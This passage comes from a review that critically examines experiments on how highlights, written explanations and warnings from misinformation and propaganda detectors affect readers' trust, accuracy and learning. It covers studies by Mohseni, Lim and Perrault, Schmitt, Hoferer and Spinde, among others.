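The drop may have come from people opening fewer verdicts rather than rejecting more of them. Agreement appears to be the share of all the stories participants shared or reported for which they opened the verdict and then followed it. If so, an unopened verdict lowers the score as much as a rejected one. The group with all the explanations opened 95% of the verdicts, significantly more than the heatmap group, whose rate the paper does not give. With an agreement score of about 0.70, the group with all the explanations must have followed roughly 74% of the verdicts they opened. If the heatmap group did the same but opened only 69%, their score would be 0.74 × 0.69 = 0.51, which matches the reported score.

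Coincidence also makes 0.51 look too low to be simple rejection. Someone who ignored the machine and judged 68.4% of stories correctly would agree with a 75%-accurate machine on about 59% of them:

0.684 × 0.75 + 0.316 × 0.25 ≈ 0.59

If people left some verdicts unopened, that would easily explain a lower score, which would otherwise be odd. Perhaps the heatmaps made people lose interest in the machine.

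The heatmaps also didn't help people predict the machine's verdicts. The heatmap group guessed 54.65% correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance and below the 59% that someone might get by giving their own opinion of each story. These figures are imprecise because each person made only four guesses. The heatmap group differed significantly from the group with all the explanations, but not from the group that saw only verdicts. In a 147-person test of *XFake* (2019), an earlier fake news detector that some of the same researchers had built, explanations did help people predict the system, though reading them took more time. That test used a different display.

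Across the groups that had a machine, people who were better at guessing its verdicts also shared more true stories (a correlation of 0.305). Mohseni and colleagues suggest that these people could tell when the machine would fail. But knowledge of the news would produce the same correlation, because the machine was usually right, so anyone who knew whether a story was true would usually guess the verdict too.

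Mohseni and colleagues tested sharing accuracy in the unaided group, the group with only the verdict and the group with all the explanations. They left out the heatmap group, which would have been the most important comparison, so we don't know whether that group's lower trust led to better or worse sharing.

A better argument for the authors' view is that distrust might help people outside the experiment. The models were 73.65% accurate on stories from the same website that supplied their training data. A model that relies on keywords could do much worse on new topics, just as the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" would fail on other texts. A sceptical reader might therefore do worse in this experiment but better later. Even so, the heatmaps showed only part of the basis for the machine's verdict, which also depended on the articles' sources. The explanations people saw affected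 how they rated the machine. The group whose charts showed the role of articles and sources gave it the highest rating, 13 points above the heatmap group, although the machine's accuracy was fixed at the same level for both.

In the preprint, Mohseni and colleagues write that people adjusted their trust "for model limitations". In the published 2021 abstract, they write that people adjusted it to "their perceptions of model limitations". This more careful wording fits the data better.

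Lai and Tan had found the opposite, that heatmaps made people follow verdicts on hotel reviews more often. People judging hotel reviews had little idea which words were sensible clues, whereas news readers may have seen that a few keywords could not show whether a story was true. The news readers also had to click to see a verdict, which made it easier to ignore. The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell which explanation is right.

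Explanations other than highlights can also reduce trust in a warning. In *Reliability Matters*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 2,692 people, showing them warnings on fake news about COVID-19. Some warnings came with bar charts scoring the content, source and user comments, but no highlighted text. People trusted the warnings without charts more.

### Marked words in a mock fact-checker

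In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) compared several popular kinds of explanation with a verdict alone. Their 180 participants each judged 12 political headlines, half of them true, in posts that looked like Facebook's. Every post carried a verdict of true or false. One group of 30 saw only the verdict, and each of five other groups of 30 also saw a different kind of explanation.

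Three of the explanations used deeper shades or longer bars for headline words with more influence. They imitated displays based on attention, LIME and SHAP (a Shapley method). The attention version used a single colour, while the other two also showed which verdict a word supported. The remaining two explanations showed social media comments or excerpts from other news articles. All five were mock-ups, so the researchers could give the three word-based versions the same scores and vary only the design.

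People rated how true each headline was on a four-point scale, and Lim and Perrault converted the ratings into an agreement score from 1 to 4. The average score was 3.24 with the verdict alone, 3.21 with the attention display and 3.49 with the SHAP display. Only the SHAP display significantly increased the score over the verdict alone. None of the explanations significantly changed how willing people were to share the stories.

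The difference between SHAP and attention was also significant, although both gave the words the same weights. As with the two-colour highlights on hotel reviews, the better-performing display showed which answer each word supported. In this study everyone could already see the verdict, so the colours cannot have revealed it. Lim and Perrault suggest that showing the direction of each word's influence made the explanation more visually convincing.

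People's agreement scores also varied less with some of the explanations. The standard deviation was 0.57 with the verdict alone, 0.44 with SHAP and 0.39 with LIME, and both reductions were significant. Lim and Perrault take this as a sign that people relied on the explanations. Part of the effect may come from the scale, because scores have less room to vary as they approach the maximum of 4. With 30 people per group, a few sceptics could also noticeably raise a group's standard deviation.

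The experiment cannot show whether people were wise to rely on the explanations, if they did. Lim and Perrault calculated agreement with the fact-checker by comparing people's answers with the actual truth of the headlines, which works only if every verdict was right. People therefore could not have relied on the fact-checker too much. If a verdict had been wrong, equally uniform answers would have meant more people making the same mistake.

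Two participants raised a different problem, that people could reword their posts once they learned which words the machine treated as suspicious. Lim and Perrault therefore suggested that word-based explanations might be better reserved for system designers and professional fact-checkers.

### Describing the wording instead of marking it

Sun describes a wider shift in research from highlights towards explanations in sentences. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, tested such explanations without highlighting any text or showing a separate verdict. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, write two kinds of explanation for claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Content explanations covered the claim's wording and structure, including emotional language, so they used much the same clues as a keyword heatmap. Social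 explanations covered the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy, and the setting of the claim.

In the first of two experiments, 213 people each judged eight claims about COVID-19. Those who received explanations judged each claim before and after reading the explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.67% |
| Content | 73.06% |
| Social | 70.64% |
| Both, in agreement | 85.06% |
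| Both, in conflict | 60.56% |

Either kind of explanation helped, and two that agreed helped more. But the explanations indicated whether a claim was likely true or false, so readers could follow them much as they would a verdict. The averages also combine cases where the explanations pointed to the right answer with cases where they didn't.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the larger pool of claims makes the results harder to interpret. Its final verdicts were right 67.45% of the time overall, but only 43.67% of the time when its two explanations agreed. People could hardly have reached 85% by following explanations that were usually wrong, so the 24 claims that Gong and colleagues selected for their experiments were probably not representative of the pool. People might do much worse with agreeing explanations for other claims.

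The second experiment, with 231 people, covered both COVID-19 and politics and showed the two explanations one after the other. When the second agreed with the first, accuracy was between 69% and 78%, depending on the topic and the order. When they conflicted, it fell to between 22% and 35%. People without explanations scored 48% on COVID-19 and 56% on politics, though Gong and colleagues did not include them in the statistical tests. Accuracy with conflicting explanations was well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that these explanations steered people towards the wrong answer.

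People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. In the first experiment, participants rated conflicting explanations as more useful than a content explanation alone (4.84 against 4.39 on a seven-point scale), although their accuracy was 12 points lower with the conflicting explanations. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare highlighted words with written reasons for judging a review fake or genuine. People rated the written reasons higher for clarity, satisfaction, trust and help with decisions, but these ratings do not establish that written reasons would lead to more accurate judgements.

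## Highlights against written explanations on a fact-checking dashboard

Gong and colleagues found that written explanations can strongly affect readers' judgements, but they did not compare them with highlights. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues compared the two on a news dashboard in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), using crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and journalists.

Their data come from an experiment the team had already described in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024). Both papers report 600 recruits, 167 exclusions and several identical test statistics. BIFOLD, the team's institute in Berlin, confirms in *Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025) that the later paper incorporates the earlier work. The two papers therefore count as one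 experiment, and each contains details the other lacks.

### Three versions of the dashboard

Participants judged eight news items about crime, the environment and gender, taken from Snopes and PolitiFact. They rated how true each item was, then saw the dashboard and rated it again. The dashboard always showed the item's source and date, along with the machine's verdict as a truthfulness score between 0 and 100%. Each participant used one of three versions:

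- **Verdict only** (133 crowdworkers): no explanation.
- **Highlights** (140 crowdworkers): yellow marks on claims worth checking, cyan marks on emotional or manipulative language, and a label that rated the text as easy, medium or hard to read.
- **Written explanations** (133 crowdworkers): a few sentences on why the item was true or false.

The researchers imitated what an ideal system might produce instead of using a real model. They chose the verdicts and added the highlights by hand, and based the written explanations on the work of human fact-checkers at Snopes. The results therefore don't depend on the abilities of an old model, but a real model's explanations can be wrong and might help less.

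The comparison also gave written explanations a large advantage in content. Highlights only mark words already in the story. On the Eastmoor story, they would put yellow on "doubled the fluoride in its tap water in March" and cyan on "shocking" and "furious". A written explanation could settle the question by telling the reader that the water laboratory measured the same fluoride level in February and March. If written explanations did better, the reason could be this extra evidence rather than the use of sentences.

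The highlight version also included the readability label, so any effect of this version could come from the yellow marks, the cyan marks, the label or some combination. The researchers added the label to balance the amount of information between versions, assuming that reliable outlets use more complex language.

### Higher ratings for both additions

Crowdworkers rated both highlights and written explanations significantly more useful and easier to understand than the verdict alone. Written explanations had a higher average usefulness rating than highlights (6.3 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant.

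The published test statistics give an idea of how large these effects were. The Mann-Whitney test, which Schmitt and colleagues used, compares every person in one group with every person in the other. Its result for the usefulness of highlights, 7,525, converts into a probability:

1 − 7,525 / (133 × 140) ≈ 0.60

A random person from the highlight group would give a higher rating than one from the verdict-only group about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. For written explanations, the figure was about 67%. The results for understandability were almost the same.

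The wording of the questions makes even these modest effects hard to interpret. In the 2024 paper's questionnaire, participants rated whether "the explainability features presented" were useful and whether the explanations were comprehensible and helped them. The verdict-only group answered the same questions despite receiving no explanations. Participants who received explanations would probably give higher ratings even if the explanations had not helped them judge any of the items.

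At the end, participants could write down what else they would like to know. In the verdict-only group, 20.3% (27 people) asked how the machine had reached its scores, compared with 10.0% (14) of the highlight group and 8.3% (11) of the group with written explanations. The difference was statistically significant. The highlights and explanations evidently satisfied some people's curiosity, but a plausible and misleading explanation could have done the same.

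### What happened to accuracy

The 2025 paper reports accuracy only in a single chart. Crowdworkers and journalists both had their highest median accuracy with written explanations, but their scores also varied more than with the other versions. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the explanations left more room for individual interpretation. They report no statistical test of either difference. With only eight items, each correct answer is worth 12.5 percentage points, so small changes in a group could noticeably shift its median or spread.

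They also describe the result inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that explanations "do not consistently improve human-AI performance" and, in the next sentence, that such features generally help to increase it. In the results section, they write that explanations contributed to higher performance, but in the conclusion they write that explanations do not necessarily improve it. The cautious statements fit the evidence better, because the paper contains no test that would support the claims of improvement.

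The reported number of participants also varies. The abstract gives 406 people "including crowdworkers and journalists", but the description of the sample covers 433. The 2024 paper and *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* (2024), which presented the team's test platform, show that there were 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. The groups of journalists were very small, and the 2024 paper gives two different breakdowns of them by version: 8, 9 and 10 in the text, and 10, 7 and 10 in a table.

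The 2024 paper has overall accuracy figures, which combine the three versions:

| | Before seeing the dashboard | After seeing the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The machine was right on six of the eight items, or 75%. Crowdworkers with the dashboard were significantly more accurate than they had been alone, and more accurate than the machine. The hotel-review and news-sharing experiments did not produce this complementarity.

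The choice of items made complementarity easier to achieve. Schmitt and colleagues put the two wrong verdicts on items that were clearly true or clearly false, so that people would be more likely to notice the mistakes. The four harder items, which mixed true and false content, all had correct verdicts. A real classifier might well make more of its mistakes on the harder items, where readers are less able to correct them.

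Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the source or thinking about the item a second time, rather than from the machine. Participants seem to have made their first rating from the news item alone, before the dashboard showed them its source and date.

Journalists' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%, a difference of about two of their 216 judgements, which was not significant. They had little to gain from the machine because it was less accurate than they were. Copying its verdicts would have lowered their accuracy by 13 points, so staying at about the same level was a reasonable outcome.

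Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the level of journalists, because journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers in the highlight version (p = 0.02) but not in the version with written explanations (p = 0.32). The difference was also not significant in the verdict-only version (p = 0.06), so the same reasoning would imply that a verdict alone brought crowdworkers close to that level too. With ten or fewer journalists per version, one or two people could change whether a result was significant. A better test would compare crowdworkers who had written explanations with crowdworkers who had only the verdict, but neither paper reports that comparison.

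### When the machine was wrong

The team used the two wrong verdicts, one on a true item and one on a false item, to look for what it calls blind trust. For each item, the researchers calculated how far a person's rating moved towards the machine's. A score of 0 meant no movement towards the machine's rating, and 1 meant adopting it. Someone who first rated an item 80% true, saw a machine rating of 20% and changed their rating to 50% scored 0.5, because they had moved half the distance.

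Both crowdworkers and journalists moved much less towards the machine's verdict when it was wrong. The difference was 0.65 to 1.05 standard deviations for crowdworkers and 0.92 to 1.26 for journalists, depending on which type of correctly labelled item the researchers used for comparison. Journalists also followed the wrong verdicts much less than crowdworkers did. So people were not simply deferring to the machine, whereas the hotel-review participants nearly were, although the researchers meant the mistakes here to be noticeable.

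Even so, the wrong verdicts made both groups less accurate on those two items, though their accuracy on the other types of item rose after they saw the dashboard.

If accuracy is the share of items judged correctly, the overall figures limit how often people could have followed the machine's wrong verdicts. Crowdworkers' 82% is an average of 6.56 correct answers out of eight. At most six of those could have come from the items with right verdicts, so at least 0.56 came from the two with wrong verdicts. Crowdworkers therefore judged those two correctly at least 28% of the time (0.56 / 2), and the same calculation gives at least 56% for journalists. The true rates would be higher if people also made mistakes on the other six items, as they probably did.

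Schmitt and colleagues write that written explanations led to overreliance and blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. Their published results do not establish this, because the comparisons of right and wrong verdicts combine all three versions of the dashboard. A third of the participants saw no explanation, and the bare verdict may have misled them just as much. The papers also don't describe the written explanations that accompanied the wrong verdicts. This matters because an accurate summary from Snopes would have shown that the machine was wrong, while an explanation that supported the verdict would have needed false or misleading reasons.

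The evidence that journalists were more resistant is stronger than the evidence for why. The researchers attribute the resistance partly to media literacy, which they measured by asking people to rate their own skills, such as identifying misinformation and checking whether information is reliable. They write that journalists had significantly higher literacy, but in their table the average was 5.73 out of 7 for crowdworkers and 5.67 for journalists. Crowdworkers were as confident in their skills as journalists, although their unaided accuracy was 15 points lower. Journalists who rated themselves higher were less affected by wrong verdicts, but this result is based on only 27 people divided into three categories.

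### What readers wanted to know

When the team asked how people usually decide whether a news article is reliable, about 69% of the answers mentioned the source and its reputation, and about 16% mentioned fact-checking or looking things up. Use of language was among the less common criteria, although it is all that the cyan highlights cover. The source was also what people most often wanted more information about, including the publisher's name and trustworthiness and a link to the original article.

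Neither colour of highlight identifies the source. A yellow mark only points out a claim to check, and a cyan mark would look the same on a respected newspaper and on a hoax site. All three versions displayed the source separately, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. The source was a popular criterion, but that doesn't prove people use it well, since a reputable outlet can make mistakes and an unfamiliar one can be right. The answers came mostly from ordinary readers. Professional fact-checkers have to document their conclusions, so they may need other kinds of help.

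### The same explanation as text, speech or charts

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) varied the format of the explanation and kept its content almost the same, whereas the dashboard experiment changed both. The 375 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each judged four claims from a pool of 40, using a slider from 1 (not credible) to 100 (credible). An answer was correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale, so random answers would be right about 25% of the time.

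The text explanation gave the machine's judgement, the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of those sources. Other groups heard the same text from a synthetic voice, saw the numbers as bar and pie charts, or received the charts with text or speech. A control group had no help.

| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
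| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

Every format except charts alone significantly improved accuracy. The charts showed information about a claim and its sources but did not mark the claim's wording, so the result does not show that text works better than highlights. It does suggest that people may get less from a visual display than from a sentence with the same information.

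Even that conclusion needs some care. Text may have done better because it stated the answer more clearly. The text and speech versions began by naming the correct category, such as "somewhat credible". The charts, as the researchers describe them, showed the probability but didn't name the category, so people had to work it out themselves.

Robbemond and colleagues also acknowledge that the machine was always right and that no group saw its verdict without an explanation. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of receiving the correct answer. Anyone who set the slider to the stated probability would have got every claim right. Even the best group did so only 55.6% of the time, which is substantial underreliance.

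Participants agreed with the machine more as they went on, and overall accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth. Because the machine was never wrong, accuracy would rise whether participants were becoming more skilled or just deferring to it more. If it had been wrong on some claims, the same growing tendency to agree would have led them to accept more of its mistakes.

Accuracy ranged from 34% to 56% across the six groups, but their questionnaire ratings of trust in the system, engagement with the task and usability did not differ significantly. These ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer speech to charts.

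### Why liking a highlight is weak evidence that it helps

People can't easily tell whether a highlight has improved their answer, because on a news page, as in most of these experiments, nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right. They can report that a display was clear or made them feel more certain, but a highlight that supports a wrong verdict can also be clear and reassuring. Someone who abandons a correct answer because of such a highlight may well remember it as helpful.

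People's ratings also did not predict accuracy well with the hotel-review tutorials or with Gong and colleagues' explanations. Robbemond and colleagues cite an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which people preferred graphical explanations but were better at estimating a news article's reading time with text explanations.

Preferences also vary between people and studies. Lim and Perrault found that their participants had polarised opinions about the different explanations, so an average rating can hide one group that likes a display and another that dislikes it. Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, did not find the higher ratings seen in the dashboard experiment, although two of them also co-wrote the 2025 dashboard paper. They first showed designs to a focus group of eight people, who slightly preferred coloured passages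 in the post to quotations in the explanation. They then built working versions based on this preference and tested them on 344 people.

Bezzaoui and colleagues had participants read an online discussion about vaccine technology in which the system had flagged two of six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the flags. A second group could also open an explanation, and a third could open one that included the system's confidence in its verdict. The median rating for understandability was 5 out of 7 in all three groups, and usability ratings hardly differed. Participants with explanations agreed with the flags significantly less, with a median of 5 against 6 for those without. The study did not measure accuracy, so the explanations may have made people more critical or made them doubt correct flags.

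Ratings still help predict whether people will use a tool, which matters because a highlight cannot help someone who finds it annoying and turns it off. They would be more informative if researchers compared ratings given when the machine's verdict was right with those given when it was wrong. Schmitt and colleagues collected usefulness ratings after every item, including the two that the machine got wrong, but published only averages across items. If people rated highlights just as useful on those two items, the ratings would measure how persuasive the highlights were.

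## Highlighted propaganda techniques in news articles

The cyan marks on the dashboard covered emotional and manipulative language in general. Other tools name the specific technique, such as loaded language (emotionally charged words) or an appeal to fear. Their designers hope that readers will learn to recognise these techniques without the tool. To test this, researchers have to remove the highlights and check whether people still recognise the techniques.

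### Spans, labels and a confidence slider

Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues (2020) built an early tool of this kind, Prta (Propaganda Persuasion Techniques Analyzer). They define propaganda as a deliberate attempt to influence opinion and stress that it can be true or false, harmful or harmless. One of their examples of name-calling is a headline about the World Health Organization calling the coronavirus emergency "Public Enemy Number 1", which could be accurate and still be highlighted. Prta can't detect omission or cherry-picking, because that requires information from outside the article.

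Prta's model was trained on news articles containing about 350,000 words and punctuation marks, in which professional annotators had marked 18 propaganda techniques. One part of the model estimates whether a sentence contains any of these techniques, and another part assigns each word to one technique or to none. If the first part estimates that a sentence contains no propaganda, the model marks nothing in it, even if it contains a suspicious word.

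Prta highlights spans of consecutive words, using a different colour for each technique. Hovering over a span shows a short description. Each span has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and readers can use a slider to hide spans below a chosen threshold. Da San Martino and colleagues give the example of a 1940 speech by Winston Churchill, with the threshold set at 0.4. Prta marks flag-waving and appeals to fear, which they call understandable in a speech meant to prepare Britain for war. A lower threshold would show more spans, including more mistaken ones. The score measures only confidence that the technique is present, so a high score doesn't mean the passage is likely to be false.

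Prta also scores each article by the share of its words that are marked, so a 400-word article with 100 marked words scores 0.25. An accurate article with a short passage of abusive language can therefore score higher than a long false one written calmly.

The model often disagreed with the annotators. Its F1 score for finding spans and naming their techniques was 22.58 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's marks that are right) with recall (the share of the annotators' marks that it finds), and is high only if both are high. A model with precision and recall of about 23% each would get roughly this score. Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles*, used the same collection of articles to train a different model, which labelled whole sentences. Its appeal-to-fear labels were right 13% of the time. Its loaded-language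 labels were right 33% of the time, and it found only a fifth of the sentences that annotators had marked as loaded language.

Those figures are for software from 2020 and 2021, and both papers evaluated models without testing readers. Yu and colleagues also point out that propaganda techniques are common even in major outlets with a reputation for credibility. Even with better software, a reader who treats every highlight as a sign of unreliability would end up distrusting much of the ordinary press.

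### Asking a language model to find the techniques

Large language models removed the need to train a special classifier. In *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical*, Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2024) presented ClarifAI, which uses these models to detect and explain propaganda in news articles. They wanted to prompt slow, analytical thinking instead of quick, automatic reactions, a distinction they took from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They report that the design encouraged more critical reading in an online experiment, and they emphasise the value of the explanations.

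Several of the same researchers then built a browser extension and tested whether its effect lasts (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*). The reader selects text on a web page and right-clicks. The extension sends the text to GPT-4o with definitions and examples of 14 techniques, a list that merges some of Prta's 18 and drops one. It instructs GPT-4o to identify every occurrence, explain it and quote the exact passage. The extension then highlights those passages on the page.

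This gives readers reasons that Prta's fixed descriptions could not, but there is no confidence slider, because GPT-4o either returns a passage or doesn't. GPT-4o's political leanings may also affect which passages it returns. *Biased by design* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2025) explored this problem in a qualitative user study.

A second function uses a language model to supply background. The model searches Google up to three times, ignoring websites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as questionable, and writes a short summary with links. Unlike a highlight for loaded language, this summary can contain evidence about whether a statement is true.

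### One article with the tool, the next without it

Hoferer and colleagues recruited 506 native English speakers through Prolific and excluded people with a background in media or political studies. They thought of the tool as a possible inoculation, after a theory in psychology that exposure to a weakened form of manipulation helps people resist it later. The five groups received different doses:

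| Group | What they did first | First survey | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Read Article 2 | 100 people | 82 |
| Low dose | Read a list of the 14 techniques, then Article 2 | 103 | 86 |
| Medium dose, explanations | Read Article 1 with highlights and explanations, then Article 2 without the tool | 102 | 81 |
| Medium dose, background | Read Article 1 with highlights and background, then Article 2 without the tool | 101 | 87 |
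| High dose | Read Article 1 with all three, then Article 2 without the tool | 100 | 88 |

A week later, everyone who returned read Article 3 without help.

Hoferer and colleagues calculated a critical-thinking score from participants' answers to six questions taken from the ClarifAI study. After each article, participants rated on a seven-point scale, for example, whether their thinking had been more like a quick skim or a slow, careful read, and whether it had felt automatic or effortful.

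All three groups with the tool scored significantly higher on Article 1 than the control group did on Article 2. The high-dose group had the clearest advantage (t = −3.693, negative only because the researchers subtracted the higher average from the lower). The size of the effect follows from t and the number of people in each group:

3.693 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.52 standard deviations

The same calculation gives about 0.33 for the group with explanations and 0.28 for the group with background. The three versions of the tool did not differ significantly, so giving readers more information may not have worked any better.

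The advantage disappeared on Article 2, which everyone read without the tool, and no two groups differed significantly. Scores in each of the three tool groups fell significantly from the first article to the second. Hoferer and colleagues conclude that people had used the tool as a "crutch" and had not learned to read more critically by themselves.

### Different articles could produce the same pattern

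In the first comparison, people with the tool read Article 1 and people without it read Article 2. Nobody read Article 1 without the tool. If Article 1 simply called for more careful reading and the tool did nothing, the tool groups would still score higher on Article 1 than the control group did on Article 2. Their scores would then drop when they moved on to Article 2, and all groups would score similarly. Hoferer and colleagues report exactly these results.

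The two articles were similar in length and reading difficulty (grade levels of 12.0 and 12.3), but reading-level formulas are based on the length of words and sentences, so one article could still have been more provocative or more obviously slanted. The tool groups also always read Article 2 second, perhaps with less patience. The experiment could have separated these influences by giving half of each group the articles in the opposite order and having the control group read both. The ClarifAI result makes a real effect of the tool more plausible, but this experiment adds little further evidence.

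The critical-thinking score is also limited because it records how slow and deliberate people felt their reading was, and a tool that adds marks to inspect and explanations to read will slow almost anyone down. Someone puzzled by a wrong highlight might report just as much effort as someone who had recognized a misleading argument. Hoferer and colleagues acknowledge that the tool made people interact more with the article, and they say future experiments should require equal engagement from every group. A comparison group could, for example, mark persuasive passages by hand or read explanations of neutral passages.

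### Feeling aware of propaganda and finding it

Participants also rated whether the tool had helped them become more aware of propaganda techniques, and tool users reported greater awareness. As with the dashboard ratings, wording the question as if the tool had helped encourages favourable answers.

In a separate recognition task, people decided whether statements from the articles contained propaganda. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The tool had used GPT-4o to identify the propagandistic statements, so accuracy here partly means agreement with GPT-4o. Reading an article with GPT-4o's highlights and explanations did not measurably increase that agreement.

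DIZH, the Zurich initiative that funded the project, states on its website that people with access to the tool were better at identifying and understanding propaganda. This claim may be based on other work from the project, because the results of the recognition task do not support it.

The survey a week later gave similar results. The only significant difference in the ten possible comparisons between groups was that people who had received highlights and background scored higher than the control group (p = 0.033). One such result in ten could easily be due to chance, particularly as the high-dose group had received the same background and showed no such advantage.

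The tool may still have taught people something, even though the differences were not significant. With 100 people per group, an experiment has only about a 42% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.25 standard deviations, so Hoferer and colleagues can rule out a large lasting benefit with more confidence than a small one. Their participants also used the tool on only one article and took part for the payment. Regular users who want to read more carefully might learn more.

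### Marking biased wording

Media bias researchers have tested highlights chosen by people instead of machines. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) gave 985 Americans one slanted article each, about gun laws or abortion, from a liberal or a conservative source. They randomly varied which of three aids each reader saw: a warning about media bias before the article, highlights on biased wording, and a scale after the article showing the source's political position. The highlights marked phrases that at least three of six research team members had nominated. Hovering over a phrase showed a label such as "subjective term" and a short definition.

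Readers then rated the article on five scales, including fairness and trustworthiness. Highlights raised perceived bias by about a third of a standard deviation (F = 24.00), and the warning had a smaller effect (F = 8.29). The political scale had no significant effect.

Readers' own politics affected how much bias they saw more than any of the aids did. People saw less bias in articles that matched their views, and this explained about 11% of the variation that other factors did not, compared with 2.5% for the highlights. The highlights did not reduce this partisan gap or change people's opinions about guns or abortion.

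Every article in the experiment was biased, so a higher rating always counted as greater awareness. Spinde and colleagues point out that they don't know whether highlights would also help people recognise an article with little bias. A few highlights on a fair report could make readers unfairly suspicious, and this experiment could not detect that. People also rated each article straight after reading the highlighted text, so the experiment didn't test whether highlights affect how people judge later articles.

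### Remembering a warning

Hsu, Dai and colleagues found in *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023) that some of a warning's effect can last at least a day. They tested warnings on whole claims rather than highlighted words. Their 215 participants each judged eight political claims from PolitiFact, half of them false, and then judged the same claims again. In this second round, one group saw a stop sign with a warning on each false claim. Another group saw the stop sign with a sentence by GPT-4 describing what would have to change for the claim to be correct. A control group saw the claims alone. Everyone judged the claims a third time at least 24 hours later.

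| Claims and display | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | At least a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, no warning | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| False, warning | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| False, explanation | 41% | 77% | 69% |
| True, control group | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| True, warning group | 33% | 52% | 49% |
| True, explanation group | 35% | 44% | 40% |

Accuracy started below 50% because people could also answer that a claim might or might not be accurate, which did not count as correct. About four fifths of the improvement on false claims remained a day or more later. Explanations did not do significantly better than plain warnings at either point, and the differences were small. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the stop sign drew attention away from the sentence beside it.

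The comparison makes both displays look somewhat more effective than they were, because the researchers excluded people in those two groups who said they had not noticed any attempt to debunk the claims. They could not apply the same rule to the control group.

These people needed only to remember which claims had carried a stop sign. The experiment didn't test them on new claims, so it can't show that they had become better at spotting falsehoods. The warning group also improved by 19 points on true claims, possibly because they reasoned that a claim without a warning must be true. That worked here because every false claim had a warning and no true one did, but the same reasoning would make people believe any falsehood that real software missed.

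### Practising on marked text

The best evidence that highlights can teach something comes from two later experiments in *Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 470 people rated 23 sentences for bias. One group saw yellow highlights on sentences that media experts considered biased, another saw highlights chosen by an AI model, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated 23 new sentences without highlights.

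On the new sentences, people who had practised with the experts' highlights were more accurate than the control group by 0.25 standard deviations, a small but significant difference. The advantage from the AI's highlights was 0.21 standard deviations and not quite significant (p = 0.077). Spinde and colleagues describe AI highlights as effective in their abstract, but they base this on a test (p = 0.039) that combines the new sentences with the practice round, when the highlights were still visible. The control group also improved between rounds, by 0.21 standard deviations, so just rating sentences for bias seems to help.

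The experiment took place in November 2021, and a current model might match the experts' choices of sentences more closely. But the experts often disagreed with each other, which limits how closely a model could match them. Their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the second experiment, 846 people read whole articles. They first compared two reports on the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three people during unrest in Wisconsin, and decided which was more biased. Some saw the reports with biased phrases underlined, some with biased sentences shaded grey, and some with phrases typical of the political left or right marked. Everyone then read an unmarked article about the launch of the James Webb telescope and clicked on the wording they considered biased.

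Practice with underlined phrases had the clearest benefit (F = 44.00). It raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that depends on both misses and false alarms, by up to 0.08. People missed a lot in this task, so some of the gain may have come from clicking more readily. Highlighting whole sentences helped only when the phrases weren't underlined, presumably because people could already tell from the underlining what to look for. Marking politically typical phrases slightly lowered accuracy on the telescope article.

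The underlined phrases did not significantly help people choose the more biased of the two trial reports. This is odd because the researchers had made one report more biased by giving it more biased words, so participants could in principle have counted the underlines. They learned to find slanted phrases without getting better at judging a whole article, which is closer to what a news reader has to do.

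Practice may explain why Spinde's participants learned something and Hoferer's apparently did not. Spinde's first group judged 23 marked sentences in a row and then did the same task again, much as people practised on examples in the hotel-review tutorials. Hoferer's participants read one article with marks for up to 14 techniques, and most of the evidence about what they retained comes from their own descriptions of how they read. Hoferer's groups were also too small to reliably detect an effect like the 0.25 that Spinde and colleagues found.

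On this evidence, highlights used as exercises can teach people to spot biased wording, but reading a single news article with highlights on probably teaches little. Spinde and colleagues tested people minutes after practice and acknowledge that they don't know how long the skill lasts. Because the skill is noticing style, it would not help a reader find the plainly worded false sentence about Eastmoor's treatment plant. Kang's (2026) browser extension, *VIGIL*, similarly marks wording likely to trigger cognitive biases, whether or not the information is factual.

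## Evidence passages and AI explanations for checking claims

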